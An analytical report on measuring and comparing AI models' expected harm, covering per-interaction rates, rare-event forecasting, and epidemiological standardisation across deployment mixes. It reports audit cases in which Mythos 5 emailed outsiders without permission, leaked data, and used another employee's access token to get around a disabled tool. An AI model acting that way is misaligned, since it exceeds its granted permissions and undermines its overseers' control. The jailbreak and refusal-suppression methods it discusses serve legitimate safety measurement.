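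In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues use this example to introduce the term "user welfare safety" for how safe advice is for the particular person who acts on it. They put questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile. The judge considered the likelihood and severity of harm, so its rating loosely resembles an expected-harm score.

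The table gives the average ratings, with the range across the three models:

| Who the judge had in mind | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| A generic user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

Each model's rating drops by between 2.3 and 2.6 points from the least to the most vulnerable users. The largest gap between any two models with the same kind of user is 0.5 points. In this study, the user's vulnerability therefore affected the rating about five times as much as the choice of model did. The ranking of the models barely changed, however, and GPT-5 came first or joint first in every row.

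The first experiment holds the answers fixed, so π can't be responsible for the drop. Instead, q changes because some users are more likely to come to harm by following the advice, and s changes because they have more to lose. The comparison of ratings is well controlled, but it doesn't show whether the ratings track actual harm. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on its prompt and on the rating scale. A judge given a list of someone's problems might lower its rating of almost any advice. A point on the scale also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm, so a two-point drop can't be converted into a multiple of expected harm, such as twice or ten times.

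People often tell the model something about themselves, which changes x and lets the model adapt. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the ratings rose from about 3 to almost 4, still roughly a point below those the judge gave without seeing the user's profile. It made no significant difference whether the added facts were the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they were most likely to mention, largely because the two lists overlapped.

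Some of the remaining gap may be due to the model. A model that asked about the user's health before recommending a diet would probably do less harm to vulnerable users, and whether it asks is part of π. The experiments covered only single answers, so the models had little opportunity to benefit from asking.

### Permissions: what the model can reach

If Natanzi and Tang are right that tool access often predicts risk better than model size, permissions should have a large effect on the score. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 contain cases that fit this view, but those cases come from varied scenarios and don't measure the effect of adding one tool.

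Anthropic found that, in rare cases, Mythos 5 reports suspected wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. If it suspects fraud, for example, it may try to email the company's board or the US financial regulator. To do that, it needs both an email tool and documents that look incriminating. Anthropic advises against giving its models both powerful tools and information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. A company that follows this advice either removes the model's ability to take the action or lowers p for the situations that prompt it.

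Taking away a permission doesn't always remove the harm, though, and a worse action can become more likely under the restriction. Even more rarely, Mythos 5 leaked sensitive information to public channels, usually when private channels were blocked.

In another audit, Mythos 5 was asked to submit a code change, but the environment had disabled the usual command-line tool "due to security concerns". The model searched the system, found another employee's access token, and used it after writing in its reasoning that doing so was "ethically questionable". Officially, it had no permission to submit the change. The sum over actions therefore has to include everything the model can reach, which may be more than the deployer meant to give it.

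A controlled test would run one task many times with and without a given tool, keep the rest of the setting the same, and count the harms in each condition. Even then, the tool could change how the model behaves as well as what its behaviour can cause.

Anthropic already separates a model's dispositions from its deployment when it assesses risk. For example, it considers whether a model might undermine decisions inside a major government. It thinks this is unlikely because the model seems to lack the propensity and because governments tend to give AI systems limited and restricted roles, and it rates each as a "moderate" mitigating factor. If a ministry gave the model broad authority, the second factor would no longer apply there, even though the weights would be the same.

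## Does dividing harm by usage remove the effect of exposure?

The simplest way to adjust an expected-harm score for exposure is to divide it by the number of interactions. The result is the *crude rate*, the harm per interaction as it arises in a model's own deployment. Dividing the formula for H by N cancels the volume and leaves everything else:

H / N = Σₓ p(x) × Σₐ π(a|x) × q(a,x) × s(a,x)

The crude rate therefore still depends on the mix of situations, the safeguards and permissions, and how severely each harm affects the people it reaches.

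### What volume does to the total

Suppose a model causes one harm per 10 million interactions. Over a million interactions, the expected number of harms is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or 9.5%. If the model behaves the same way over a billion interactions, the expected number is 100 and at least one harm is practically certain. These chances are calculated as if harms occur independently. If harms cluster, as when one faulty update affected Grok's posts for 16 hours, the chance of at least one is lower for the same expected number.

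Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures. Comparing two products by their total harms would then mostly show which one is more popular. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about incident reports, where a model with more users may accumulate more failures without being less reliable.

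Dividing harm by usage corrects for exposure, but the resulting crude rate is very imprecise when the deployment is small. If a model's true rate is one harm per 10 million interactions, it will probably cause no harm in a million interactions, which gives it a crude rate of zero. If it does cause one harm, its crude rate is ten times the true rate. Severe road accidents are so rare that, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, demonstrating a difference in safety between automated driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles.

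The count of harms may also be wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts combine how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. Dividing by usage adjusts only for how much people use AI. If journalists start paying more attention to one company's chatbot, its crude rate will rise even if the chatbot and its users stay the same.

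### Per turn, per task or per user?

"Interaction" can mean a single turn (one message and the model's reply), a whole session, a completed task, a user's activity over a week, or an hour of autonomous work. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose models C and D each complete 100,000 similar programming tasks, but D takes more turns because it works in smaller steps.

| | Model C | Model D |
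|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Turns | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harms | 10 | 20 |
| Harms per 100,000 turns | 2 | 1 |
| Harms per 100,000 tasks | 10 | 20 |

Model D looks twice as safe per turn, but a company that needs the tasks done would suffer twice as many harms by choosing it. The task is the better unit here because both models do the same work. An hour of autonomous work would be a poor unit because the same weights do more work per hour on faster hardware, and so cause more harm.

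Transport statistics have the same problem. In Britain between 1990 and 2000, air travel caused 117 deaths per billion journeys and car travel 40. Per billion kilometres, the figures were 0.05 for air and 3.1 for cars. Flying was about three times as deadly as driving per journey but about one-sixtieth as deadly per kilometre, because flights are much longer than drives.

For chatbots, the choice between counting users and counting messages matters most. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Counted by message, the shares are 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for emotional attachment. Some of that difference may come from the definitions, because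 the message count for suicide also includes implicit signs. These figures describe what users bring to the model rather than harm it causes, but a harm rate would also depend on the unit. A health service planning support would want the number of people affected, while an engineer checking a filter might prefer the number of messages.

Often nobody outside the company knows any of these numbers. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* reports that in healthcare, no major regulator has established a method for turning counts of AI-related adverse events into rates. Researchers then have to use substitutes. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's official records of autonomous miles, which are close to the measure needed. For deepfakes, it estimates the number of installed programs from the "stars" that people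 give open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A star shows that someone liked a project, but not how many deepfakes they made with it.

### The crude rates of models A and B

Dividing by usage can make a comparison more misleading, even with perfect counts and an agreed unit. Suppose model A from the earlier example goes into the specialist deployment and has 1 million interactions, 10% of them risky. Model B goes into the consumer deployment and has 10 million interactions, 0.1% of them risky.

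| | Model A, specialist | Model B, consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Harms from ordinary interactions | 9 | 299.7 |
| Harms from risky interactions | 400 | 10 |
| Total harms | 409 | about 310 |
| Harms per 100,000 interactions | 40.9 | 3.1 |

Model A's total expected harm is about 1.3 times model B's, but its expected harm per interaction is thirteen times as high because model B had ten times as many interactions. Dividing by usage correctly removes this difference in volume. It does not remove the difference in the mix of interactions, whose effect on the totals was partly offset by model B's greater volume.

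The thirteenfold gap would shrink to about threefold if both models ran in the specialist deployment, and it would reverse if both ran in the consumer one. Correcting for the mix of situations therefore requires a separate adjustment, which recomputes both rates on a common set.

The mix can also change a single model's crude rate over time. If model A had another 9 million interactions, all ordinary, they would add 90 harms. The total would rise from 409 to 499, while the crude rate would fall from 40.9 to 5.0 per 100,000. Someone who saw only the rate might conclude that the model had become eight times safer.

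The same doubt applies to trends across the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI use with an index of AI incidents and found that use is rising substantially faster, which suggests that incidents per unit of use are probably falling. Either better models or a growing share of harmless requests could explain this. The indices are also rough, because the incident index doesn't separate near misses from actual harms, and the usage index combines numbers of users, amounts of text processed and money spent.

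### Forecasting harms too rare to appear in a test

A developer who wants a crude rate before release has to estimate it from tests, which are much smaller than a deployment. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model causes less than one harm per 10 million interactions would therefore take about 30 million trials without a failure.

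*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from a small test. For each query, the method estimates an *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a request for chlorine gas instructions every time in a short test may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In the formula's terms, the elicitation probability is π for one situation x, summed over all the actions that count as the behaviour.

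Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and a few have much larger ones. The more queries a model receives, the higher the largest of these probabilities is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. They convert each elicitation probability ε into a score, ψ = −log(−log ε), and let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

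log S(ψ) ≈ αψ + β

They fit α (which is negative) and β to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + β) / α

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the largest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, one query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability above about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A developer expecting 100,000 queries should plan for one that produces the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though the worst query in the test did so about once in 10,000.

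To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

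Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in the text. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

An expected-harm score, however, depends on the expected number of harmful answers rather than on the worst query. That number is the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all queries, and many small probabilities can add up even if no single query is especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude from 1,000 test queries. Dividing the sum by the number of queries gives an average that doesn't depend on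 volume, but the highest probability keeps rising as more queries arrive, so division can't remove the effect of volume from a worst-case score.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found much worse results on real prompts. They took user messages to a chatbot, all marked as toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the predicted one. The test was severe because each forecast used only 44 prompts, and an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm. But the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in users can't explain the errors. A likely cause is that a small sample can miss a rare kind of prompt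 entirely, so the forecast reflects only the common kinds.

### Estimating the probability for a single query

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a small one by brute force takes thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with *importance sampling*. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They then collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

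estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ [P_original(answer i) / P_unsafe(answer i)] × harmful(i)

Here k is the number of answers, and harmful(i) is 1 if a judge model rates answer i as harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harm each time it appears. Angell and colleagues' estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

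They also showed how much a single answer per query can miss. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B 313 harmful questions once each, both models gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%. The choice of unit again affected the comparison, since the gap of about ten percentage points appeared only with repeated attempts.

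Their most important result for crude rates is that rewording a question can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million probability of giving a harmful answer, but for one of the rewrites the probability was 19%. That rewrite was the most harmful of the 25, and an estimate as low as one in a million is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be noise. The same model could therefore have very different crude rates for two groups of users who ask for the same things equally often but phrase their requests differently. Sorting requests by topic would not reveal this difference.

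Using their estimates, Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the worst case on queries they had set aside. But they split the rewrites at random, so the model had probably been tested on other versions of most of the questions. The set-aside group was also little more than twice the size of the test group, so this experiment is weak evidence about a deployment with a million times as many queries.

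Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when the assumption fails, using a game with prompts designed to extract a secret password from a model. When they forecast from only the mildest kind of prompt and then deployed the model on the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

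More efficient sampling doesn't remove this dependence. Yang and colleagues can estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by adjusting a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common, though so far only on small models. They hold the prompt fixed, so their estimate describes the model's behaviour in one situation and doesn't measure how often that situation arises. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead draw prompts from an artificial distribution and measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. They found that the probabilities differed substantially between models, but also between prompt distributions for the same model. They therefore treat each probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and warn that it doesn't estimate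 how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

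## Can scores be adjusted to a common mix of users and requests?

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare disease rates between populations of different ages. In 2004–05, two Australian health surveys found long-term circulatory problems, such as heart disease, in 12% of Indigenous Australians and 18% of the general population. But Indigenous people had the higher rate in every age band listed over 24.

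| Age | Indigenous Australians | General population |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 5% | 2% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 4% |
| 45–54 | 22% | 14% |
| 55 and over | 42% | 33% |
| All ages | 12% | 18% |

The overall rates show the opposite because the Indigenous population is much younger, and few young people have these problems. An AI model's crude rate can mislead in the same way if the model receives an unusually large or small share of risky requests.

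### Direct standardisation

*Direct standardisation* removes the effect of the age difference. The analyst chooses a standard population and calculates what each group's overall rate would be if the group kept its own rate within each age band but had the same age distribution as the standard population. *Reflection on modern methods* describes the result as a weighted sum of age-specific rates, comparable across populations as long as the standard is the same. If the standard population had a quarter of its members in each of the four bands above, the rate of circulatory problems would be about 20% for Indigenous Australians and 13% for the general population.

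For AI models, kinds of situation take the place of age bands:

S = Σₓ w(x) × h(x)

S is the *standardised score*, and h(x) is the model's conditional harm rate in situations of kind x. The weight w(x) is the share of such situations in the *reference mix*, which is the same for every model in the comparison. Replacing w(x) with the model's own mix, p(x), gives the crude rate.

For models A and B, the earlier averages for each deployment are already standardised scores. With the consumer mix as the reference, model A scores 1.40 and model B scores 3.10. With the specialist mix, they score 40.9 and 12.7. If a share r of requests is risky, model A scores 1 + 399r and model B scores 3 + 97r. The scores are equal when 302r = 2, which makes r about 0.66%. Model A scores lower, and so is better, only when the risky share is below that level.

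Standardisation also makes scores less precise. Model B's crude rate is based on about 310 harms, so its margin of error is around 11%. Its rate on risky requests is based on just 10 harms, and a count of 10 is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 18. Risky requests dominate the score on the specialist mix, so model B's true score there could be anywhere from about 7.5 to 21, rather than the estimated 12.7.

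### Rankings that hold on every mix

Model A scores no worse than model B on every possible mix if and only if h_A(x) ≤ h_B(x) for every x.

To prove this, suppose first that A's rate is no higher than B's in every kind of situation. No share w(x) is negative, so w(x) × h_A(x) ≤ w(x) × h_B(x) for each kind, and adding these up gives S_A ≤ S_B. Now suppose that A's rate is higher in at least one kind of situation. Then A scores worse than B on a mix made up entirely of that kind, so A doesn't do at least as well as B on every mix.

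Crude rates can favour one option even when the other is better in every subgroup. One study compared two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It succeeded less often overall (78% against 83%) because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. If we take all 700 patients as the standard population, the success rates become 83% for open surgery and 78% for the other procedure. A company that gives its riskiest work to its most careful model could see the same reversal in its harm rates.

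As the analyst distinguishes more kinds of situation, it gets harder to find a model that is better in all of them. Suppose two models are equally good and chance alone decides which has the lower measured rate in each kind. With two kinds, one model will be lower in both half the time. With ten, one model will be lower in all ten only about once in 500 comparisons.

### Indirect standardisation and driverless cars

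Sometimes an analyst knows a group's total harms and its mix, but has too little data to estimate a separate rate for each kind of situation. *Indirect standardisation* borrows the rates from elsewhere. The analyst applies a standard set of rates to the group's own mix, which gives an expected number of harms, and then divides the observed number by the expected one:

ratio = Σₓ p(x) × h(x) / Σₓ p(x) × h₀(x)

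Here h₀(x) is the standard rate for situations of kind x. Researchers use a very similar method to compare driverless cars with human drivers. They use human crash rates as the standard, and the mix is where and when the driverless cars drive.

Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in several American cities by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. The benchmark comes from police records for the same cities. Waymo adjusts it by leaving out freeways, adding an allowance for unreported crashes, and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

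The time of day also makes a large difference to crash rates. *Do time of day and day of week matter* found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average, depending on the day and the severity of the crash. Human drivers who covered the same places at the same times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers in general. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%.

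That adjustment favours Waymo, which published the study, so an outside comparison is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas and years, again without freeways. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. The comparison didn't match the time of day because the human mileage data didn't include it. Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, so matching it would probably have increased the gap.

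Teoh and colleagues also had to make sure that "crash" meant the same thing for both groups, because adjusting for places and years would otherwise have been of little use. Companies with driverless cars had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report real collisions. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged that only 22% were, or might be, serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police.

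The mix of cities can't explain Waymo's advantage, because its highest injury crash rate in the five cities it lists (0.86, in Los Angeles) is below the lowest human benchmark (1.95, in Phoenix). Particular driving conditions within a city could still favour humans. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared 2,100 accidents involving automated or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 accidents involving human drivers. Accidents were less likely with automation in most of the matched scenarios, so humans might have the lower accident rate in a place where the remaining scenarios are common enough.

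Indirectly standardised ratios have a serious weakness for comparing models, because each ratio depends on the benchmark for that model's own deployment. Waymo reports 65% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Its own crash rates are similar (0.86 and 0.67 per million miles), but the benchmark is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. If one company ran cars in Los Angeles and another ran identical cars in San Francisco, the second would appear to have much safer technology.

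The same thing happens with model A. Suppose the standard rates are 2 harms per 100,000 ordinary interactions and 250 per 100,000 risky ones, halfway between the two models. Model A's ratio is then 40.9 / 26.8 = 1.53 in the specialist deployment (53% worse than the standard) and 1.40 / 2.25 = 0.62 in the consumer one (38% better), even though its weights are the same in both. *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression* warns that such ratios can be compared with the standard but not with each other.

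Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang (2026), in *Indirect standardization*, consider the terms "direct" and "indirect" misleading because the two methods are mathematically identical. In indirect standardisation, the observed and expected totals are also weighted sums of conditional rates, but the weights come from the group itself. Two models with different mixes therefore have observed-to-expected ratios based on different weights. Indirect standardisation suits a single deployment with few harms, for comparing a model with a standard on the work it actually has.

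### How much of the gap is due to the model?

Standardisation shows what two models would score on a common mix. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that can be used to work out how much of the gap between their crude rates comes from the models and how much from the mix. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that her method is a special case of one that economists later developed to study wage gaps.

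Kitagawa's two-part formula is:

gap = Σₓ p̄(x) × [h_A(x) − h_B(x)] + Σₓ h̄(x) × [p_A(x) − p_B(x)]

The bars mark averages over the two models. The first sum weights the differences in harm rates by the average mix, and the second weights the differences in mix by the average harm rates. The crude rates of models A and B differ by 37.8 harms per 100,000 interactions, which splits as follows:

| Kind of request | Part due to rates | Part due to mix |
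|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9495 × (1 − 3) = −1.9 | 2 × (0.9 − 0.999) = −0.2 |
| Risky | 0.0505 × (400 − 100) = 15.2 | 250 × (0.1 − 0.001) = 24.8 |
| Total | 13.3 | 24.6 |

The totals add up to 37.8 before rounding. These figures don't necessarily show that the models account for 35% of the gap and their deployments for the other 65%.

Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which gives a different answer. It starts from one of the two cases and changes one thing at a time. If we start with model B in the consumer deployment, swapping in model A changes the rate by −1.7. Moving model B to the specialist deployment instead adds 9.6. These changes add up to 7.9, and the remaining 29.9 is an *interaction*, which appears only when the model and the mix both change. Model A is much worse than model B on risky requests, and this raises the rate much more in a deployment that has many of them.

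The two-part formula splits the interaction equally, adding 14.95 to each part, but nothing in the data requires an equal split. If we start with model A in the specialist deployment, the difference between the models is 40.9 − 12.7 = 28.2. The part due to the model can therefore be −1.7, 13.3 or 28.2, or from −4% to 75% of the gap, depending on the convention. It is clearer to report the effect of a specific change. Replacing model B with model A would prevent 1.7 harms per 100,000 interactions in the consumer deployment but add 28.2 in the specialist deployment.

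Percentages are awkward even without an interaction term, because the two parts can have opposite signs. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* attributes 178.7% of a rise in dengue to higher rates within age groups and −78.7% to changes in the population's ages. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of Kazakhstan, withdrew an earlier statement that about 95% of the improvement came from lower mortality within birthweight groups. It now reports −8.01 deaths per 1,000 from lower mortality within the groups and +0.45 from a less favourable distribution of birthweights.

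Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, face a similar difficulty with AI. They propose a system that monitors a deployed AI and divides the AI's expected harm among its datasets, hardware and models. They call this division operational because behaviour alone may not reveal a unique contribution for each component, and their rating procedure has to assign any interactions somewhere. They also say that risk is not a single number belonging to an AI model in isolation.

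### Weighting refusals by real requests

Yu and colleagues, whose review covered 210 safety benchmarks, show how to do part of this adjustment with public data. They multiply a model's failure rate in each category of harmful request by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for 20 models from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests about violence and extremism, which looks like a small difference. But sexual requests were 7.5 times as common in WildChat, so Haiku's calibrated frequency was 1.15% of all requests for sexual content and 0.12% for violence. (One table in the paper attaches these values to the wrong categories, but the appendix has them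 right.)

This calibration preserves the ranking of the models within any one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence. Although Yu and colleagues state that it preserves the ranking, it can change the ranking by total over several categories, as two of their models show. The last two columns give the number of harmful requests answered per 100,000 requests of all kinds.

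| Category | Prevalence | Claude 3 Opus refuses | Llama 3 8B refuses | Opus answers | Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 13 | 25 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 136 | 164 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Unweighted average or total | 6.91% in total | 85.1% | 82.9% | 2,000 | 1,368 |

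Opus refuses more often than Llama in three of the four categories and on the unweighted average. But Llama refuses more often in the fourth, sexual content, which makes up 86% of the harmful requests. Weighted by prevalence, Opus therefore answers about 2.0% of all requests in a harmful way, compared with about 1.4% for Llama. Opus would have the lower rate if sexual content fell below about 28% of harmful requests and the other three categories kept their relative sizes.

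These models date from 2024 and serve only as an illustration. Calibrated frequencies also leave out the chance that an answer leads to harm (q) and the severity of that harm (s), so an erotic story and a plan for recruiting extremists each count as one failure. If an answer in the other three categories did more than about 15 times as much harm as an answer with sexual content, Opus would again have the lower total.

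Yu and colleagues also work through an example that includes these later steps. They estimate how much a company might have to pay each year because its chatbot reproduces copyrighted text:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo complies with a copyright-related jailbreak | 0.6% |
| Share of requests that are jailbreaks | 1% |
| An infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% |
| Requests a year (1,000 daily users, 10 requests each) | 3.65 million |
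| Damages in a typical case | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000. Yu and colleagues round each factor to roughly a power of ten and get $10,000. They present the result only as an order of magnitude, partly because they had no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright and used the share for all jailbreaks instead. The figure for typical damages is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread they report, the average is about 13 times that midpoint. Only the compliance rate describes the model. With the same model, a platform with a million daily users would have a thousand times the liability.

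In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from chatbots' answers to American teenagers about suicide attempts. Their estimate is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models' answers fell short of the researchers' standard equally often (12.5%). The total is higher mainly because the researchers attribute about 20 times as many of these conversations to GPT-5.6 Sol, the more popular model. Per conversation, the estimated harm is roughly a third lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Sonnet 5.

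### What a fair comparison requires

Direct standardisation requires a harm rate for each kind of situation, and these rates can't be worked out from a model's total harm and its mix alone. Suppose we knew only that model A caused 40.9 harms per 100,000 interactions, with 10% risky requests. Its rates per 100,000 could be 1 for ordinary requests and 400 for risky ones, or 45 and 4. Data from a second deployment with a different mix could identify the rates, provided that they were the same in both deployments. In general, the analyst needs at least as many deployments as there are kinds of situation, or records that show which kind each harm came from.

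The adjustment also requires data from every model on every kind of situation in the reference mix. If no one consults a coding assistant about self-harm, there is no observed harm rate for it in those conversations, and reweighting can't supply one. The analyst can leave such conversations out of the comparison or test the model on them separately.

The categories must be fine enough that each contains the same sort of request for every model. Suppose that "risky" covers both skilled and clumsy attacks, and that clumsy ones never cause harm with either model. Model A causes 800 harms per 100,000 skilled attacks, and model B causes 1,000. Model A serves specialists, and half of their risky requests are skilled attacks, so its rate for risky requests is 400. Model B serves consumers, and only a tenth of their risky requests are skilled attacks, so its rate is 100. These are the rates in the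 running example. Standardising them to the specialist mix gives model B the better score, 12.7 against 40.9, even though model A is better on skilled attacks and ordinary requests and equally good on clumsy attacks.

Sorting requests by topic won't necessarily prevent this, as Angell and colleagues' reworded questions showed. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an operation and role-playing a story. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer harms, which makes the estimates less precise.

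The adjustment has to sort users as well as requests into categories, because a model with more vulnerable users may have a higher conditional harm rate than another model that gives identical answers. Four topics and three levels of vulnerability already make 12 combinations, and conversation records often don't show how vulnerable the user is.

A common mix also does nothing to equalise safeguards. Despite their identical weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would get different standardised scores on any mix that includes enough cyberattacks. To compare weights, the analyst can apply a common q₀ and s₀ to every model's actions:

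h*(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) × q₀(a,x) × s₀(a,x)

The adjustment requires a record of what each model did, including actions that a safeguard stopped. A record of only the harms that reached people would make a dangerous model look safe if a good filter stopped its harmful actions.

### Choosing the reference mix

Epidemiologists have long chosen standard populations. *Age standardisation* notes that people generally regard the choice as arbitrary, even though it can change the results. A young standard population produces lower death rates than an old one, as the United States found when it replaced its 1940 standard population with the much older population of 2000.

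*Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics* describes an early textbook in which Woods and Russell warned that the choice of standard could in theory cause extreme bias. They thought this would happen in practice only if the standard's age composition was "so very bizarre" that hardly anyone would accept it. This is reasonable for mortality, since death rates rise with age almost everywhere, and a population with high death rates at 50 will usually have high ones at 70 too. There is less reason to expect a model that handles ordinary requests well to handle risky ones well. Models A and B rank in opposite orders under the consumer and specialist mixes, even though both mixes are plausible.

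A hospital choosing a model can use the mix of questions it expects from its own staff and patients. A public ranking has no obvious mix to use. Pooling every company's traffic would let the most popular product largely determine the weights, and companies would have to share data they usually keep private. WildChat is public, and its conversations can also be replayed through other models, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has sampling bias. It is a collection of chatbot conversations, so it can't show how often an agent that manages servers will face a dangerous request.

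Keeping the mix fixed for years makes it possible to follow trends, but the mix gradually stops resembling real use. Health agencies face the same trade-off as populations age, though people's use of AI can change much faster than a country's age structure. One solution is to recalculate old scores whenever the mix is updated, which is easy if the conditional harm rates are still available.

Whoever sets the mix should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer of model A could pick the consumer mix, the developer of model B could pick the specialist mix, and each could truthfully claim to have the safer model. Publishing the share of risky requests at which the ranking flips, here 0.66%, makes it harder to hide that a mix was chosen to favor one model. A buyer who expects 3% of requests to be risky can then see that model B is the better choice without accepting either developer's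 mix.

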